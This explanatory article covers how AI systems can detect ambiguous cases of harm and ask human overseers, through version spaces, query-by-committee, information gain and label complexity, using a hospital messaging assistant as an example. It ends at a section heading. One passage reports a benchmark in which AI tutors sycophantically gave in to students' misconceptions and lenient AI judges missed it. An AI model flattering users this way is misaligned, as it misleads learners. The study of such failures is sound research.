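# Asking humans to resolve ambiguous cases of harm

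## Why a system would ask people about unclear cases of harm

An AI system that must avoid harm usually learns what harm is from examples that people have labelled, because nobody has managed to write a rule that covers every case. Any set of examples leaves some cases unclear. Designers can have the system guess in those cases, refuse to act, or ask a person and learn from the answer. Machine learning researchers have long studied this kind of asking under the name *active learning*, usually to reduce the cost of labelling. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use it to catch cases in which a system would otherwise act on a misunderstanding of its examples.

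### Labels that fit two concepts

The standard illustration is a fable in which the army trains a neural network to pick out photographs of tanks half hidden among trees. The network correctly sorts both the training photographs and a batch the researchers had held back, but it fails completely on new photographs. All the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones.

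The tank experiment almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay, collects printed versions of the story dating back to 1992. They contradict one another on nearly every detail, and none leads to a report of an actual experiment. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled suggesting, after a talk on tank recognition in Los Angeles around the early 1960s, that the network had only separated a bright picture from a dim one, but he never claimed that anyone had confirmed this.

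The fable's logic still holds. Every photograph's label is correct under two concepts, "tank" and "sunny". More photographs from the same two days would not help, and neither would testing on the held-back batch, because it contains the same coincidence. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published the story in 1992, remarked that one could equally well say the network had used a different definition all along, and the new pictures only revealed it.

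Researchers have documented cases of the same fault, several of them in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee, Yao and Finn note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that a classifier can come to rely on the drain and then do worse on patients who have not been treated yet. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospital systems. This is indirect evidence that the models relied on traces of where an image came from, and it doesn't show which traces.

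The same problem can occur in text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately created it by filtering restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on the resulting 4,038 reviews learned to predict a positive verdict wherever "ambiance" appeared. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to human values, testing whether language models learn the fundamental value or only a surface preference.

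*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* grants that such bias is real but argues that the fable exaggerates it. Engineers now brighten, darken and crop training images at random, so a network can't easily rely on overall brightness, and few coincidences hold throughout a large and varied collection. In one comparison the essay cites, a car classifier became much less accurate but did not fail completely when researchers moved it to a different image collection, with its accuracy falling from 57% to 36%.

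Brightening the photographs at random works well for tanks because the engineers already know that light has nothing to do with tanks. The method carries over badly to harm. The engineers could vary consent at random across examples of harm to teach the system to ignore it, but they would first have to know that consent has nothing to do with harm, which is uncertain.

Harm also differs from tanks in how a system's beliefs can be checked. A wrong belief about the physical world can be tested, but values have no such ground truth, according to *Value generalisation 2*, a recent essay on how AI systems extend human values to new situations. Somebody can walk up to the tank and look, but the system can learn only from people whether a breach of confidence counts as harm in the sense that the people who wrote the labels had in mind.

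### The 2016 problem statement

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues posed this as a research problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calling it *inductive ambiguity identification*. Induction is the step from particular examples to a general concept. In their version of the fable, the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the Soviet tanks are all in sunshine and the American tanks are all under cloud. They want a classifier that detects that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asks the user about it, rather than one that guesses the right concept.

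Taylor and colleagues state the problem as identifying such ambiguities automatically while "querying the user only when necessary". Without the limit on queries, the problem would be trivial, since a system could ask about everything. They also want a guarantee that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes at all, because in some settings a single one can be catastrophic.

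A few terms make the problem exact. An *overseer* is a person with authority to say whether a case counts as harm. A *query* is a question that the system puts to an overseer, about one case, a comparison of cases, or a rule. A *reading* of harm is one hypothesis about what the labelled examples mean by "harm", and it gives a verdict on every case, including cases that nobody has labelled. Write *h*(*x*) for the verdict of reading *h* on case *x*, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. If *H* is the set of readings that the system considers, and it has received labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ on cases *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, then the *version space* is the set of readings that get every label right:

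*V* = { *h* in *H* : *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* }

A case *x* is *ambiguous* if two readings in *V* give different verdicts on it. In the fable, *V* contains both "tank" and "sunny", so a tank under cloud is ambiguous.

Lee and colleagues use a looser version that suits neural networks, which rarely fit their data perfectly. They accept every predictor whose average error on data like the training data stays below a small threshold. They treat two predictors as the same if they make the same prediction on every case in a finite, unlabelled sample of what the system will meet. The system then doesn't need to ask about a difference between two readings that no real case will bring out.

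### The loop

Put together, these pieces make a procedure of five steps.

1. Keep several readings. The system holds on to the different concepts that fit the labels, or to a manageable sample of them, instead of settling on one.
2. Detect a split. When a new case arrives, the system compares the verdicts of the readings it has kept, in practice often by counting the votes of a committee of models.
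3. Ask. If the verdicts differ, the system puts a query to an overseer. The case has to be one that separates the readings: an American tank in sunshine will do, while a tank at dusk might only sharpen the line between bright and dim.
4. Update. The system strikes out the readings that the answer contradicts, or gives them less weight.
5. Act. The system acts on the answer, and handles later cases without asking wherever the surviving readings agree.

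Asking saves the overseer's time mostly because the system updates its understanding of the goal after each answer. If the overseer labels the sunlit tank as American, the system can rule out the reading "American means dim". That also removes the doubt about every other photograph for which only that reading gave a different label. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* contrasts this with a system that merely notices an unfamiliar image and has a person label it. That system gets only one label from the person's answer, whereas a system that updates its readings also learns about the goal itself.

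Lee and colleagues built the loop for images and text. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. A single network learns two classifiers, which are trained to fit the labels but to disagree on new, unlabelled pictures, so one may come to sort by animal and the other by background. The system then requests labels for the pictures on which the two differ most and keeps the classifier that scores better. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between them. In tests where the misleading feature coincided perfectly with the training labels, the method did better with four new labels than two conventional retraining methods did with 128.

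That result depends on a supply of unlabelled cases in which the two features don't occur together, and such cases may be scarce outside the laboratory. A benchmark from Aligned AI, a company that works on this problem, tests how well methods perform when they are scarce. Its training images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD", and an algorithm must recover two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. The company found that Lee and colleagues' method worked best when about half of the unlabelled images paired a face with the wrong word. Its own method, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 when only one image in ten had the wrong word, on a scale where mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

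A system has reason to keep several readings even though most classifiers report their confidence, because a classifier that has learned the wrong feature can be confident about cases it gets wrong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy problem in which one feature determines the label and another usually goes along with it. The learned boundary tilts towards the second feature, so the classifier is confidently wrong across a large region. A learner that asks only about cases where its confidence is low never asks about that region, and instead uses its questions on cases near the boundary that it mostly gets right already. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the background in photographs of birds will confidently label a waterbird on land as a land bird. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues got better results by averaging the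 uncertainty over whole sources of data, such as all the pictures from one region, and asking about the sources with the highest average.

Keeping several readings protects the system only if the set *H* includes the intended reading to begin with, because ruling out wrong readings can't add the right one. Learning theorists call this assumption *realizability*. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that track their own uncertainty. Such a classifier will be uncertain about a sunlit American tank if it has a variable for how much light matters, but finding the right variables is hard in practice.

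A split can also stay hidden because the description of the case leaves out what matters. *Value generalisation 2* reports an informal trial of this with Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. The prompt reworked the old joke in which Diogenes refutes Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken, but described the chicken only as a small, pale, stupid fellow whom Diogenes held by the neck. The model concluded that the fellow was human and did not ask what he was. One trial with one prompt proves little about how often this happens, but it shows one way the loop can fail before the system asks a question.

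According to the essay, a stream of human corrections will probably never teach a system to extend values correctly by itself, so that ability should be built directly. The essay still describes it as a gain if a system can recognize unfamiliar situations and bring in a human, and that gain is enough to justify asking.

The kind of doubt the system has matters. With *too few examples*, the overseers have a definite verdict in mind, but no label so far has revealed it. With a *noisy answerer*, an overseer knows the right verdict but sometimes gives the wrong one, through haste or a misread question. With a *vague concept*, even a careful overseer who has all the facts has no settled verdict to report. The five steps as they stand suit a shortage of examples, and a system that follows them takes every answer at face value.

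### A running example: the hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to write and send messages to patients and their families. Staff have labelled a stock of past messages as harmful or harmless, and the assistant must not send a harmful one. Its overseers are the members of staff whom the hospital has authorised to decide what counts as harm. Three readings fit every label so far:

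- P: a message is harmful if it causes bodily injury.
- I: a message is harmful if it sets back someone's interests without that person's consent.
- D: a message is harmful if it causes injury or distress.

The assistant gives P a weight of 0.5, I 0.3 and D 0.2. Each weight is the assistant's estimate of the probability that the staff meant that reading. The numbers are made up for this example.

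Two of the labelled messages show why the labels cannot be used to choose between the three readings. One, labelled "harmful", told a patient to take ten times her prescribed dose, and she fell ill. The label is correct under all three readings, because the message injured her body, set back her interests without her consent, and caused injury or distress. The other, labelled "harmless", reminded a patient of an appointment, and its label is also correct under all three.

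Now three new messages come up.

In Case A, someone tells a daughter her father's diagnosis without his permission. The father never finds out and the daughter takes the news calmly, so nobody is injured or distressed, but the disclosure damaged his interest in keeping the diagnosis private.

Case B gives a patient the grim prognosis that he asked for. He is distressed, and he consented.

In Case C, a patient gets a bill for a test that she did not need. The test did not injure her, but she loses money without having agreed to it, and the bill upsets her.

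| Message | P | I | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled: wrong dose | harm | harm | harm |
| Labelled: appointment reminder | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Case A: diagnosis to the daughter | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Case B: prognosis on request | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Case C: bill for a needless test | no harm | harm | harm |

All three new cases are ambiguous because the labelled examples include no breach of confidence, no bad news that a patient had asked for and no improper bill, just as the photographs in the fable include no tank under a cloudy sky. A language model trained on a lot of text about medical privacy may well produce a judgement on case A, but that judgement is a guess about what this hospital's staff meant by their labels, and the labels don't confirm it. An assistant that kept only its leading reading, P, would classify all three messages as harmless and send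 them.

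## Detecting ambiguity by disagreement within a committee of models

The hospital assistant can detect that its readings disagree on case A because it holds P, I and D as an explicit list. A trained model has no such list, because even a small neural network has a version space too large to write out, and training normally produces just one reading from it. The usual remedy is to train several models on the same labels, show each the new case, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the labels leave the case open.

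### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the method, which trains an even number of models on the same labels and asks about an input that half of them call positive and half negative. A yes-or-no question divides the version space (the set of models consistent with the labels so far) into two parts, and the answer rules out one of them. If the parts are equal, either answer rules out half of the version space, which is worth one *bit* of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. For most models of interest, the version space has too complex a shape to measure, so nobody can calculate which questions would divide it evenly. But if the committee members are random draws from the version space, the share of them that vote "harm" estimates the share of the whole space that would.

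A guessing game shows how many questions this can save. A learner has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and a teacher tells it whether each number it names is too high or too low. A learner that always names the middle of the remaining interval cuts it to about a thousandth of its original length in ten questions. Naming numbers at random works much worse, because more and more of them fall outside the interval, where the learner already knows the answer. Seung and colleagues also point out that their method becomes slower to use as the committee improves, because it takes longer to find a case on which the members still disagree.

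Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed the simplest version, a committee of two that watches a stream of cases:

1. Take the next unlabelled case from the stream.
2. Draw a reading at random from the version space, in proportion to its weight, and note its verdict. Then make a fresh draw and note that verdict too.
3. If the verdicts match, discard the case and go back to step 1.
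4. If they differ, ask for the label and strike out every reading that the answer contradicts.
5. Stop after a long enough run of cases without a disagreement.

If the readings that vote "harm" have a combined weight of *p*, two independent draws disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the hospital, this probability is 42% for case A (the diagnosis disclosed to the daughter), 32% for case B (the prognosis on request) and 50% for case C (the bill for a needless test).

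Step 5 has an exact form. If the designers tolerate an error rate of ε and a probability δ that the procedure fails, and the learner has asked *n* questions so far, the run of agreements must be longer than

(1/ε) ln( π²(*n* + 1)² / 3δ )

With both ε and δ at 5%, the learner may stop after 84 agreements in a row if it has asked nothing yet, or after 180 if it has asked ten questions. So in this setting a long silence from the committee really does mean that the learner knows enough. The proof needs independent draws from the version space, an intended reading that lies inside it, and an overseer who never answers wrongly. (For some classes of concept Freund and colleagues also prove that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions.)

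The algorithm picks its questions from cases that occur in practice. Some earlier learning algorithms made up their own, and when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters, many of the generated images contained no recognizable character. An assistant that asks only about messages it is about to send will not show staff meaningless examples like these.

### Scoring the disagreement

Two draws can show that a case is open, but an assistant with several disputed messages and one overseer on duty also has to decide which to raise first. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, rank cases by *weighted vote entropy*. If reading *h* has weight *w*ₕ, the weight behind verdict *y* on case *x* is

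*P*(*y* | *x*) = the sum of *w*ₕ over all readings with *h*(*x*) = *y*

and the vote entropy is

−Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) log₂ *P*(*y* | *x*), summed over the possible verdicts *y*.

The score is 0 when every reading agrees and reaches 1 bit when the weight divides evenly between "harm" and "no harm".

In case A, only reading I votes "harm", with a weight of 0.3, so the vote entropy is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or 0.88 bits. In case B, only reading D votes "harm", with a weight of 0.2, which gives 0.72 bits. In case C, readings I and D both vote "harm", with a combined weight of 0.5, and the entropy is 1.00 bits. The assistant therefore asks about case C, the bill, first. Without the weights, all three cases would split two to one, and the assistant would have no reason to ask about any of them first.

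If the overseer says the bill is harmful, the assistant rules out P, rescales the weights to 0.6 for I and 0.4 for D, and asks one more question, about either A or B, to decide between them. If the overseer says "no harm", only P remains and the assistant doesn't need to ask anything else. Starting with the bill takes 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.7 when starting with A and 1.8 when starting with B.

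### Discounting noise

Vote entropy measures uncertainty about the answer, but the assistant asks questions to reduce uncertainty about the readings. These uncertainties differ when the answer depends partly on chance. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) therefore scores a question by its *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about the readings.

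Calculated directly, this would mean working out a new set of weights for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby and colleagues avoid that with a symmetry from information theory: an answer reveals exactly as much about the correct reading, on average, as the correct reading would reveal about the answer. The learner can then compute the gain from predictions that its members already make. Let *p*ₕ(*x*) be the probability, according to reading *h*, that the overseer will answer "harm", and let *S*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Then

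gain(*x*) = *S*( Σ *w*ₕ *p*ₕ(*x*) ) − Σ *w*ₕ *S*( *p*ₕ(*x*) )

or, in words, the entropy of the committee's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members.

Suppose a draft message tells a patient to take one tablet, but the scanned prescription is too blurred to show whether the tablets are the strong kind, which would injure her, or the weak kind, which would not. All three readings put the chance of harm at 0.5, so the average prediction is also 0.5, with an entropy of one bit, the same as for the bill. But each reading also has an entropy of one bit on its own, so the subtraction leaves zero. From an answer, the assistant would learn about the tablets but not about what the staff mean by harm. With the bill, each reading gives a definite verdict and the verdicts conflict, so there is no individual uncertainty to subtract. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the same condition, in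 which the members are individually confident but disagree, and this happens only when the data allow several explanations.

The last column of the table assumes an overseer who gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the case.

| Message | Chance of "harm" | Entropy of the average | Gain, no slips | Gain, one slip in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Case B | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
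| Case C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Blurred prescription | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The slips roughly halve what the assistant can learn from A, B and C but don't change their order, because the formula subtracts the same 0.47 bits from each. The subtraction changes the order only when some cases are noisier than others. Methods that omit the subtraction can then keep selecting the noisiest cases, as Houlsby and colleagues note.

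Even when the gain is zero, the assistant has an obvious reason to check the prescription before sending the message about the tablets: the stakes, which information gain ignores. The formula also treats a vague concept as noise. If every model in the committee predicts that careful staff would split evenly over a message, the gain is again zero, and the hospital may never learn that its staff disagree.

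A high score can also mislead. Freund and colleagues construct a problem with two hidden thresholds, one for each of two kinds of case. A learner can keep asking about one kind forever, gaining a full bit of information each time, and remain as wrong as ever about the other. A hospital assistant with this problem would keep refining its estimate of how bad a bruise must be to count as an injury and never ask about confidentiality. A committee that filters a natural stream avoids this because its members soon agree on messages about bruises, but an assistant that picks the highest-scoring message from a pool has no such protection. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) attributes the problem to the standard score, which targets information about the model's parameters. It argues that the learner must also consider which inputs it will need to make predictions about.

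Designers often want to ask several questions at once because retraining a large network after every answer takes a long time. According to *BatchBALD*, applications usually send the few highest-scoring questions together. But five nearly identical bills would each score 1.00 bits, so the staff would get the same question five times.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, however well the system chooses which case to ask about. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses expected information gain to choose sets of items for people to rank, though it tests this mainly on simulated annotators.

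### Where the members come from

The theory requires drawing committee members at random from the version space, which is practical only for small models. Other methods approximate this, each making the members differ in its own way.

The common methods use randomness to make the models differ. A designer can train the same network several times from different random starting values, or train each copy on a different random resample of the labels. *Dropout* takes less computation because it uses one network and switches off random parts of it at each prediction. These methods are easy to run, but the disagreement they produce may reflect the randomness more than any real gap in the labels.

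Nguyen and colleagues use a different method for decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no tests. They score each tree by its share of errors plus a penalty for every branch end, and their committee is every tree whose score is within a set margin of the best. All of these trees explain the labels nearly as well as each other, so when two disagree, both answers come from plausible explanations. In one of their tests, each case has 20 features and the label depends on a combination of two of them. A committee whose members each see a random subset of the features or data can miss that combination by chance, but an exhaustive list can't. They report that their committee beat randomized ones across synthetic data and 20 real datasets, particularly when the labels were moderately noisy.

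The method relies on recent algorithms that can list all such trees. For many other kinds of model, listing them all would take far too much computation. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee realizability, because short trees may be unable to represent the true boundary.

A better-fitting tree gets a larger weight, proportional to exp(−β × score), where β controls how sharply the weights favour the best trees. Nguyen and colleagues use the weights to calculate an *effective committee size*, the exponential of −Σ *w*ₕ ln *w*ₕ. This size is 2.8 for the hospital's three readings and falls to just under 2 if the overseer calls the bill harmful. It is 1 when a single reading has all the weight.

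They keep trees that are near-duplicates of one another and treat the number of them as evidence for the pattern they share. That seems doubtful for harm. There might be a hundred slightly different classifiers for bodily injury and only two for a setback to someone's interests, and that ratio would depend more on the modelling method than on what the staff had in mind.

Without training any models, a designer can give the same written policy to language models from different companies and compare their verdicts. These models may differ in more than a random seed, since different teams trained them. But they are just the ones commercially available, not a sample from the set of readings that fit the hospital's labels, so a three-to-one vote among them doesn't estimate what fraction of the version space classifies a case as harm.

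### Blind spots in common

Suppose two members are each wrong about one case in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one case in a hundred, and they disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both are wrong on one case in ten and they never disagree, so the committee can't detect ambiguity even though its members are just as accurate.

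An early test of this method with language models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested it on *reward models*, which learn from people's choices to score the quality of a text. They made copies of one language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random final layer and its own resample of the data, and trained them on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human verdict on the one where the copies disagreed most, until they had 4,096 verdicts. The resulting model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection methods did no better.

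The selection rule might have been at fault, or all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with an artificial labeller whose answer probabilities they knew exactly, and checked whether the copies disagreed more on the cases they got wrong. Disagreement and error were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the cases by disagreement and by error gave the same order. The correlation rose modestly with more copies and with larger models.

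Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too alike because all started from a single pretrained model, but they did not test this by training members from separate starting points. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used a similar committee on simulated robots and Atari games, where it saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. The committee method can therefore work, but its success seems to depend heavily on the data and on how the members are produced. The largest model that Gleave and Irving tried had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, so the correlation they found should not be assumed to hold for current systems. The concern about a shared starting point still applies, since designers commonly fine-tune several copies of one base model. If all the copies inherit a leaning towards reading P, they will vote unanimously to send all three of the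 hospital's messages.

### What splits between language-model judges pick out

*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among raters to find images that are borderline under a written safety policy. A language model proposes a scene near the edge of the policy, and an image generator draws it. One image shows six puppies for sale in a shopping mall, each in its own transparent compartment, like items in a vending machine. Three raters and the classifier under test then judge the image separately. The system labels the image *hard* if the raters all disagree with the classifier or if they disagree with one another. When the raters disagree with one another, they see each other's arguments and vote again. If they still disagree, three stronger models decide.

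The raters and the classifier all agreed on 347 of 392 proposals. The raters unanimously contradicted the classifier on seven and split on the other 38. The debate resolved 27 of those splits, and the remaining 11 went to the stronger models.

The hard cases worked well as examples in the main test, which used images that an older model had misjudged. Given only the policy, Gemini 3 Flash missed 41.3% of the unsafe images. It missed 29.7% when it was also given four examples retrieved from a pool of 350 ordinary images, and 24.5% when the four came from a pool of 50 hard cases. The margins of error for the last two figures overlap slightly, and there was no pool of 50 ordinary images for comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, the hard cases reduced the miss rate only from 72.6% to 70.4%.

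The hospital assistant needs to find cases that people find ambiguous, and useful examples may not be ambiguous to people. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving two trained experts 100 images found through disagreement between models and 100 produced by an ordinary process, without telling them which were which. The experts disagreed on 24 of the first hundred and 17 of the second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

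The three raters were separate calls to one model, which may partly explain why they came to agree after debating. It also makes the debate risky to copy. If a hospital let its models debate first and sent staff only the cases where they still disagreed, staff would have received 11 cases instead of 38 because one model had come to agree with itself. In this study, the models labeled the classifier's training examples, and no overseer had ruled on them.

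*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) used models from two companies as judges and had people check cases where the judges agreed as well as cases where they disagreed. Its benchmark tests whether an AI tutor gives in when a student defends a misconception by citing class notes, misapplying advanced jargon, or pleading with the tutor not to correct them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as tutors and then judged 4,529 of the final replies.

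The researchers reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges split and concluded that the tutor had given in to the student in 520 of them. The splits therefore mostly reflected a lenient judge, and hardly ever an open question. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies in all, while Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as tutor, although the final labels counted 322 of them as sycophantic, so the judges split on its replies exactly when Claude objected. It also passed most of the replies in which Claude, as tutor, had given in, so favouring its own work can't fully explain its leniency.

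A system that updated the weight of each model's vote after every answer could have lowered GPT-5.2's weight once the overseers had sided with Claude in the first few dozen splits. It could then have stopped asking them about most of the remaining splits.

The replies on which the judges agreed are more troubling. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of these, of which 98 were usable, and found 10 that they considered sycophantic but both judges had passed. If the sample is representative, both judges missed a failure in about 400 of the nearly 4,000 replies on which they agreed, almost as many as the 520 failures found through their disagreements. Because the sample is small, the estimate has a wide margin, from roughly 225 to 710. The reviewers had also designed the benchmark, and other teachers might disagree with them about when tact becomes giving in.

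Even at the low end of that range, a committee's agreement is weak evidence that a case is clear unless someone has checked how often the committee agrees on the wrong verdict. Counting splits doesn't measure this, but the hospital could estimate it by having its overseers review a random sample of the messages on which the committee agreed. The overseers might also find a reading that the whole committee missed. If one in ten agreed verdicts is wrong, a random sample of 30 such messages has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong verdict.

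## How many answers it takes to settle the boundary

A hospital planning its staff's time needs to know roughly how many questions the assistant will ask before it can mostly work alone. Each answer is a label, and learning theorists call the number of labels needed to reach a chosen error rate the *label complexity*. Ten answers can be as informative as hundreds of random labels. But the proofs assume that the intended reading is among those being considered and that every answer is correct, and most also assume that future cases resemble past ones. All three assumptions are doubtful for harm.

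### Asking only where readings disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed the method from which most of this theory grew. It relies on the *disagreement region*, the set of all cases on which at least two readings in the version space differ. The learner takes cases from a stream and handles each one as follows:

1. If all surviving readings give the same verdict, record that verdict as the label and don't ask.
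2. If any two of them differ, ask the overseer.
3. Strike out every reading that the answer contradicts, and work out the new, smaller disagreement region.

This rule checks every surviving reading, however little weight it has, while a committee of two draws only two readings and may miss a rare one that disagrees.

The learner's error rate can be no higher than the probability that a random case falls in the disagreement region. The intended reading always survives, so another surviving reading can be wrong only where the two differ, which is always inside the region. The probability of landing in the region is also the chance that the learner would learn anything from one more random label, so random labels become less useful as the region shrinks.

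The exact region is hard to compute for anything as complex as a neural network. Cohn and colleagues approximated it with two networks that both fit the labels, one trained to call as few cases positive as possible and the other as many as possible. They asked for labels on cases where the two networks differed. In a test of predicting whether an electrical grid was at risk of overload, they started with 500 random examples and added 2,000 chosen this way. The error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples.

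An assistant that compares only the two extreme readings can miss part of the region, though. Suppose that, of the hospital's three readings, P (bodily injury) classifies the fewest messages as harmful and D (injury or distress) the most. Both classify case A, the diagnosis disclosed to the daughter, as harmless, so the assistant would send the message without asking, even though reading I (a setback to interests without consent) classifies it as harmful.

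### A severity threshold

The savings are easiest to see when the readings differ in a single number. Suppose everyone agrees that a message is harmful if the injury it risks is severe enough, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the threshold is unknown. Suppose also that messages are spread evenly along the scale and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The disagreement region is the gap between the most severe case labelled "no harm" so far and the mildest case labelled "harm". The learner has to narrow this gap to 1% of the scale to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

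A learner that can choose which severity to ask about can halve the gap with each question, as in the guessing game, so seven questions are enough to narrow it to 1%. With random labels, the gap has an average width of 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* labels, so narrowing it to 1% takes about 200. Narrowing it to 0.1% would take three more chosen questions, or ten times as many random labels.

The hospital assistant has to wait for real messages, so it can't freely choose which severities to ask about. If it asks only about messages that fall in the gap, it needs about ten questions on average to reach an error of 0.01, slightly more than the seven it would need if it could choose freely. It still has to see about 200 messages, but it labels the other 190 or so itself. It would ask about 13 questions over its first thousand messages and only one or two over the next thousand.

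### The disagreement coefficient

Thresholds are easy to learn because a threshold close to the right one disagrees with it only on cases near the boundary. More generally, according to *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015), a problem is easy if good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of cases, because the learner can then focus on those.

Hanneke turned this into a number, the *disagreement coefficient*, in 2007. Let *h*\* be the intended reading, and let *B*(*r*) be the set of readings that differ from *h*\* on at most a fraction *r* of cases. As *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) defines it, the coefficient is

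θ = the largest value, over all *r* > 0, of Pr( some reading in *B*(*r*) differs from *h*\* on a random case ) / *r*

For the severity scale, *B*(*r*) contains the thresholds within *r* of the right one. Each differs from the right one on at most a fraction *r* of messages, but together they disagree over a band of width 2*r*, so θ is 2. When θ is large, readings that are each nearly right still disagree as a group over a large part of the space.

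If the intended reading is in the set and no answer is wrong, the number of questions needed to reach an error of ε is roughly

θ × *d* × log(1/ε)

Here *d* is the *VC dimension* of the set of readings, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of cases to which the readings can assign every possible combination of verdicts. For thresholds, *d* is 1, because no threshold can classify the milder of two injuries as harm and the more serious one as harmless.

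The formula comes from counting rounds. Suppose the surviving readings all differ from the intended one on at most a fraction *r* of cases. The disagreement region then has a probability of at most θ*r*. To halve *r*, the learner needs to get its error within that region below 1/(2θ). Labelling random cases from the region achieves this with about 2θ*d* labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each round therefore needs about the same number of labels, however small *r* is, and reducing the error to ε takes log₂(1/ε) rounds.

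For the threshold, the formula gives 2 × 1 × ln 100, or about nine questions. The formula leaves out constants, so its close match with the figure of ten is partly luck. It is safer to use the formula as a guide to how the number of questions grows.

The number of answers needed grows quickly with the complexity of the readings. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features of a message and reports harm if the total is above zero. If the cases are spread evenly over a sphere in the space of features, θ is about the square root of the number of features, according to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023). With 100 features and a target error of 1%, the rough formula gives 4,600 questions, against about 10,000 random labels. At a target of 0.01%, the figures are about 9,200 and a million. Choosing questions therefore saves little until the classifier is fairly accurate. Cohn and colleagues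 warned in 1994 that with a complex concept, the disagreement region can cover the whole space until the concept is nearly learned, so the method may start to help only when it is no longer needed.

### When choosing questions barely helps

Suppose the hospital sends 100 kinds of message in equal numbers, and exactly one kind is harmful, for a reason unrelated to the others. There are then 100 possible readings, one for each kind. Each time the assistant asks about a kind and is told "no harm", it can rule out only one reading. It needs about 50 questions on average and 99 in the worst case, and no way of choosing them does better. Labelling messages at random would take about 100 labels on average to find the harmful kind, so choosing the questions only halves the number needed.

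Any two of these readings differ on only 2% of messages, but at least two of them disagree on every message, which makes the disagreement coefficient 50. The coefficient never needs to exceed 1/ε, and most of the savings disappear when it comes close to that limit. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a larger version in which each case has *n* yes-or-no features and only one combination of them is positive. A learner that has to be certain may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is more than a million for 20 features.

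Parts of harm could well look like this. A learner can close in on the boundary of a rule about the severity of injuries, but with a list of unrelated exceptions, such as never mentioning a patient's stay in the psychiatric ward to an employer, learning one exception gives no clue to the next. The error rate also hides the problem, because an assistant that classified all 100 kinds as harmless would be right 99% of the time. With a target error of 1%, it could stop before asking anything.

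Taylor and colleagues point to later work in which a different type of question, asking for a counterexample to the learner's current reading, speeds up learning exponentially in some cases. In the hospital, the assistant could propose that all 100 kinds are harmless and ask for an exception, and a member of staff who knew the answer could settle it at once. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) finds that asking people to compare cases can also exponentially reduce the number of questions needed for linear boundaries. That result requires further assumptions, such as a clear margin around the boundary. Without them, the number of questions needed in the worst case is still proportional to the number of cases.

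### When no reading is perfect

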